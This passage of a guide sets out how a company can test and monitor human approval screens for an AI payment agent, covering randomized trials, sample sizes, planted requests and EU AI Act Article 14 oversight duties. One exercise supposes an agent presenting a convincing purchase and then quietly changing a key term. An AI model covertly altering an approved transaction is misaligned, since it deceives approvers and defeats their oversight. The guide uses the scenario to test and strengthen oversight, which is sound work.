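| "When did the bank details change?" | The log, with a link to the record |
| "Why pay today and not next week?" | Reruns without the discount, or the agent's answer marked "not tested" |
| "Would you still pay if the order were for €42,000?" | Reruns with that order |
| "Is the new account genuine?" | A call to the supplier on a number the company already had |

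The agent should not answer the last question, because it has no evidence beyond the records, and a fluent reply might stop the approver from making the call. The company should also write the suggested questions for high-risk requests in advance, since an agent that gave the bank change no weight is unlikely to suggest asking about it.

### Setting up the test

Before adopting a screen, the company should try it on people who do similar work. It should assign them at random to the new screen or to a plain log with the same facts, so that only the layout differs. A third group could use the new screen without the reason line. If this group does just as well, the company can skip the reruns.

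Each person then judges four kinds of request.

| Payment | Reason on the screen | What a careful approver does |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Correct | Approves it |
| Sound | Wrong | Reports the wrong reason, and may still approve after checking the records |
| Should be refused | Correct | Refuses it |
| Should be refused | Wrong | Refuses it and reports the wrong reason |

The test needs all four combinations of good or bad payment and right or wrong reason. If wrong reasons appeared only with bad payments, an approver who refused a payment because the account had changed would seem to have spotted the wrong reason without ever having read it.

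Some wrong reasons should contradict the log, such as "the invoice matches the order" when the order is for €42,000. Others should cite a true fact that made no difference in the reruns. People can detect these only by opening the record of the reruns, so including them also tests whether people use the links. Hossain and colleagues call for this kind of study.

The main results are the share of bad payments that people approve and the share of sound payments that they approve. The company should also record how long each decision takes and how confident the person is that it is right. The Brier score compares confidence with results. It is the average of

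(confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 90% confident and right scores 0.01, and someone who is 90% confident and wrong scores 0.81, so lower is better. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, their own screen scored 0.143 and the plain log 0.164. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

Participants should judge the reason only after they have approved or refused the payment. Asking them beforehand would prompt them to check something they might otherwise have skipped.

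Tsipursky suggests another exercise in which the agent presents a convincing purchase and then quietly changes an important term. The company checks whether employees notice, whether the software cancels the approval, whether the executed purchase matches the approved one, and whether administrators can reconstruct what happened.

### How many requests the test needs

Suppose the company hopes for the same improvement that Hossain and colleagues observed, from 32.5% of bad requests approved with a log to 24.2% with the better screen. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large (the power of the test), and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If all decisions are independent, the number of bad requests per screen is

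n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% and 80%. With p₁ = 0.325 and p₂ = 0.242, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.219 + 0.183) / 0.083² ≈ 460

Decisions by the same person are not independent, because some people are more suspicious than others. If each person judges m bad requests and the correlation between two of their decisions is ρ, the company has to multiply n by

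1 + (m − 1)ρ

With six bad requests per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5. The test then needs about 690 bad requests per screen, or 115 people. With a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 1,150 requests and 192 people. The company won't know the correlation beforehand, so it should run a small pilot to estimate it.

Anthropic avoided this problem by giving each tester only one dangerous command. That design needs about 460 people per screen but is more realistic, since a bad request arrives among many ordinary ones. The company should also use many different invoices, because if everyone judges the same six bad payments, adding people won't show whether the screen helps with others.

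Showing that the screen does not obstruct legitimate work takes even more data. Suppose the true approval rate for sound requests is 87.5% with either screen, which is the rate Hossain and colleagues found for the log. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of more than 5 percentage points, the company needs about 690 sound requests per screen, again assuming independent decisions.

These calculations don't depend on how rare bad requests are, but the number of requests people must judge does. If only 1 request in 100 is bad, people have to judge 46,000 requests per screen to see 460 bad ones. A company could compare the screens using a set in which half the requests are bad, then run a smaller test with very few bad requests to see whether people stop paying attention. Hossain and colleagues also recommend varying the proportion of bad requests.

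### Signs that the screen is failing

Approvers' habits change after the test ends, so the company should keep watching for four signs.

| Sign | How to measure it | A harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval times do not vary with risk | Compare small routine payments with large payments to changed accounts | The approver phoned the supplier before opening the request |
| Nobody opens the trace links | Count openings on requests where only the linked record reveals the problem | The first view contained everything she needed |
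| People accept wrong reasons as often as correct ones | Compare requests that differ only in the reason | People ignore the reason line and judge the records well |
| Refusals rise across the board | Compare refusals of sound and bad payments | The agent has started to propose worse payments |

Ordinary usage data show the first sign and give a rough idea of the second. To check for the other two, the company needs requests whose right answer it already knows, so it has to plant some among the real ones. The software must ensure that approving a planted request does nothing, as Anthropic did by changing only the text on the screen. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when.

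If refusals rise equally for sound and bad payments, the screen has made people more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart. The company should then look for warnings that appear too often. A notice about changed bank details is of little use if it appears on half of all requests because suppliers have corrected their postal addresses.

### What Article 14 requires

Some companies will also have a legal duty to make human oversight work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people responsible for oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

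- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or stop the system safely

Under Article 14, human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it. The article doesn't require either a decisive factor or a complete trace. A screen with only an approve button would probably fall short, because it does little to help the approver interpret the output and gives them no way to override it.

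Knowing about automation bias doesn't stop people from overrelying on a system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider could display a banner warning against overreliance while the organisation using the system sends each approver hundreds of requests a day. Planted requests would show whether oversight still works under those conditions.

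The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

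Besides credit assessment, Annex III covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. It doesn't list invoice payments, so the accounts department can choose its own approval screen. But a bank whose agent helps decide whether to lend to individuals will have to show that its staff can understand and overrule the agent.
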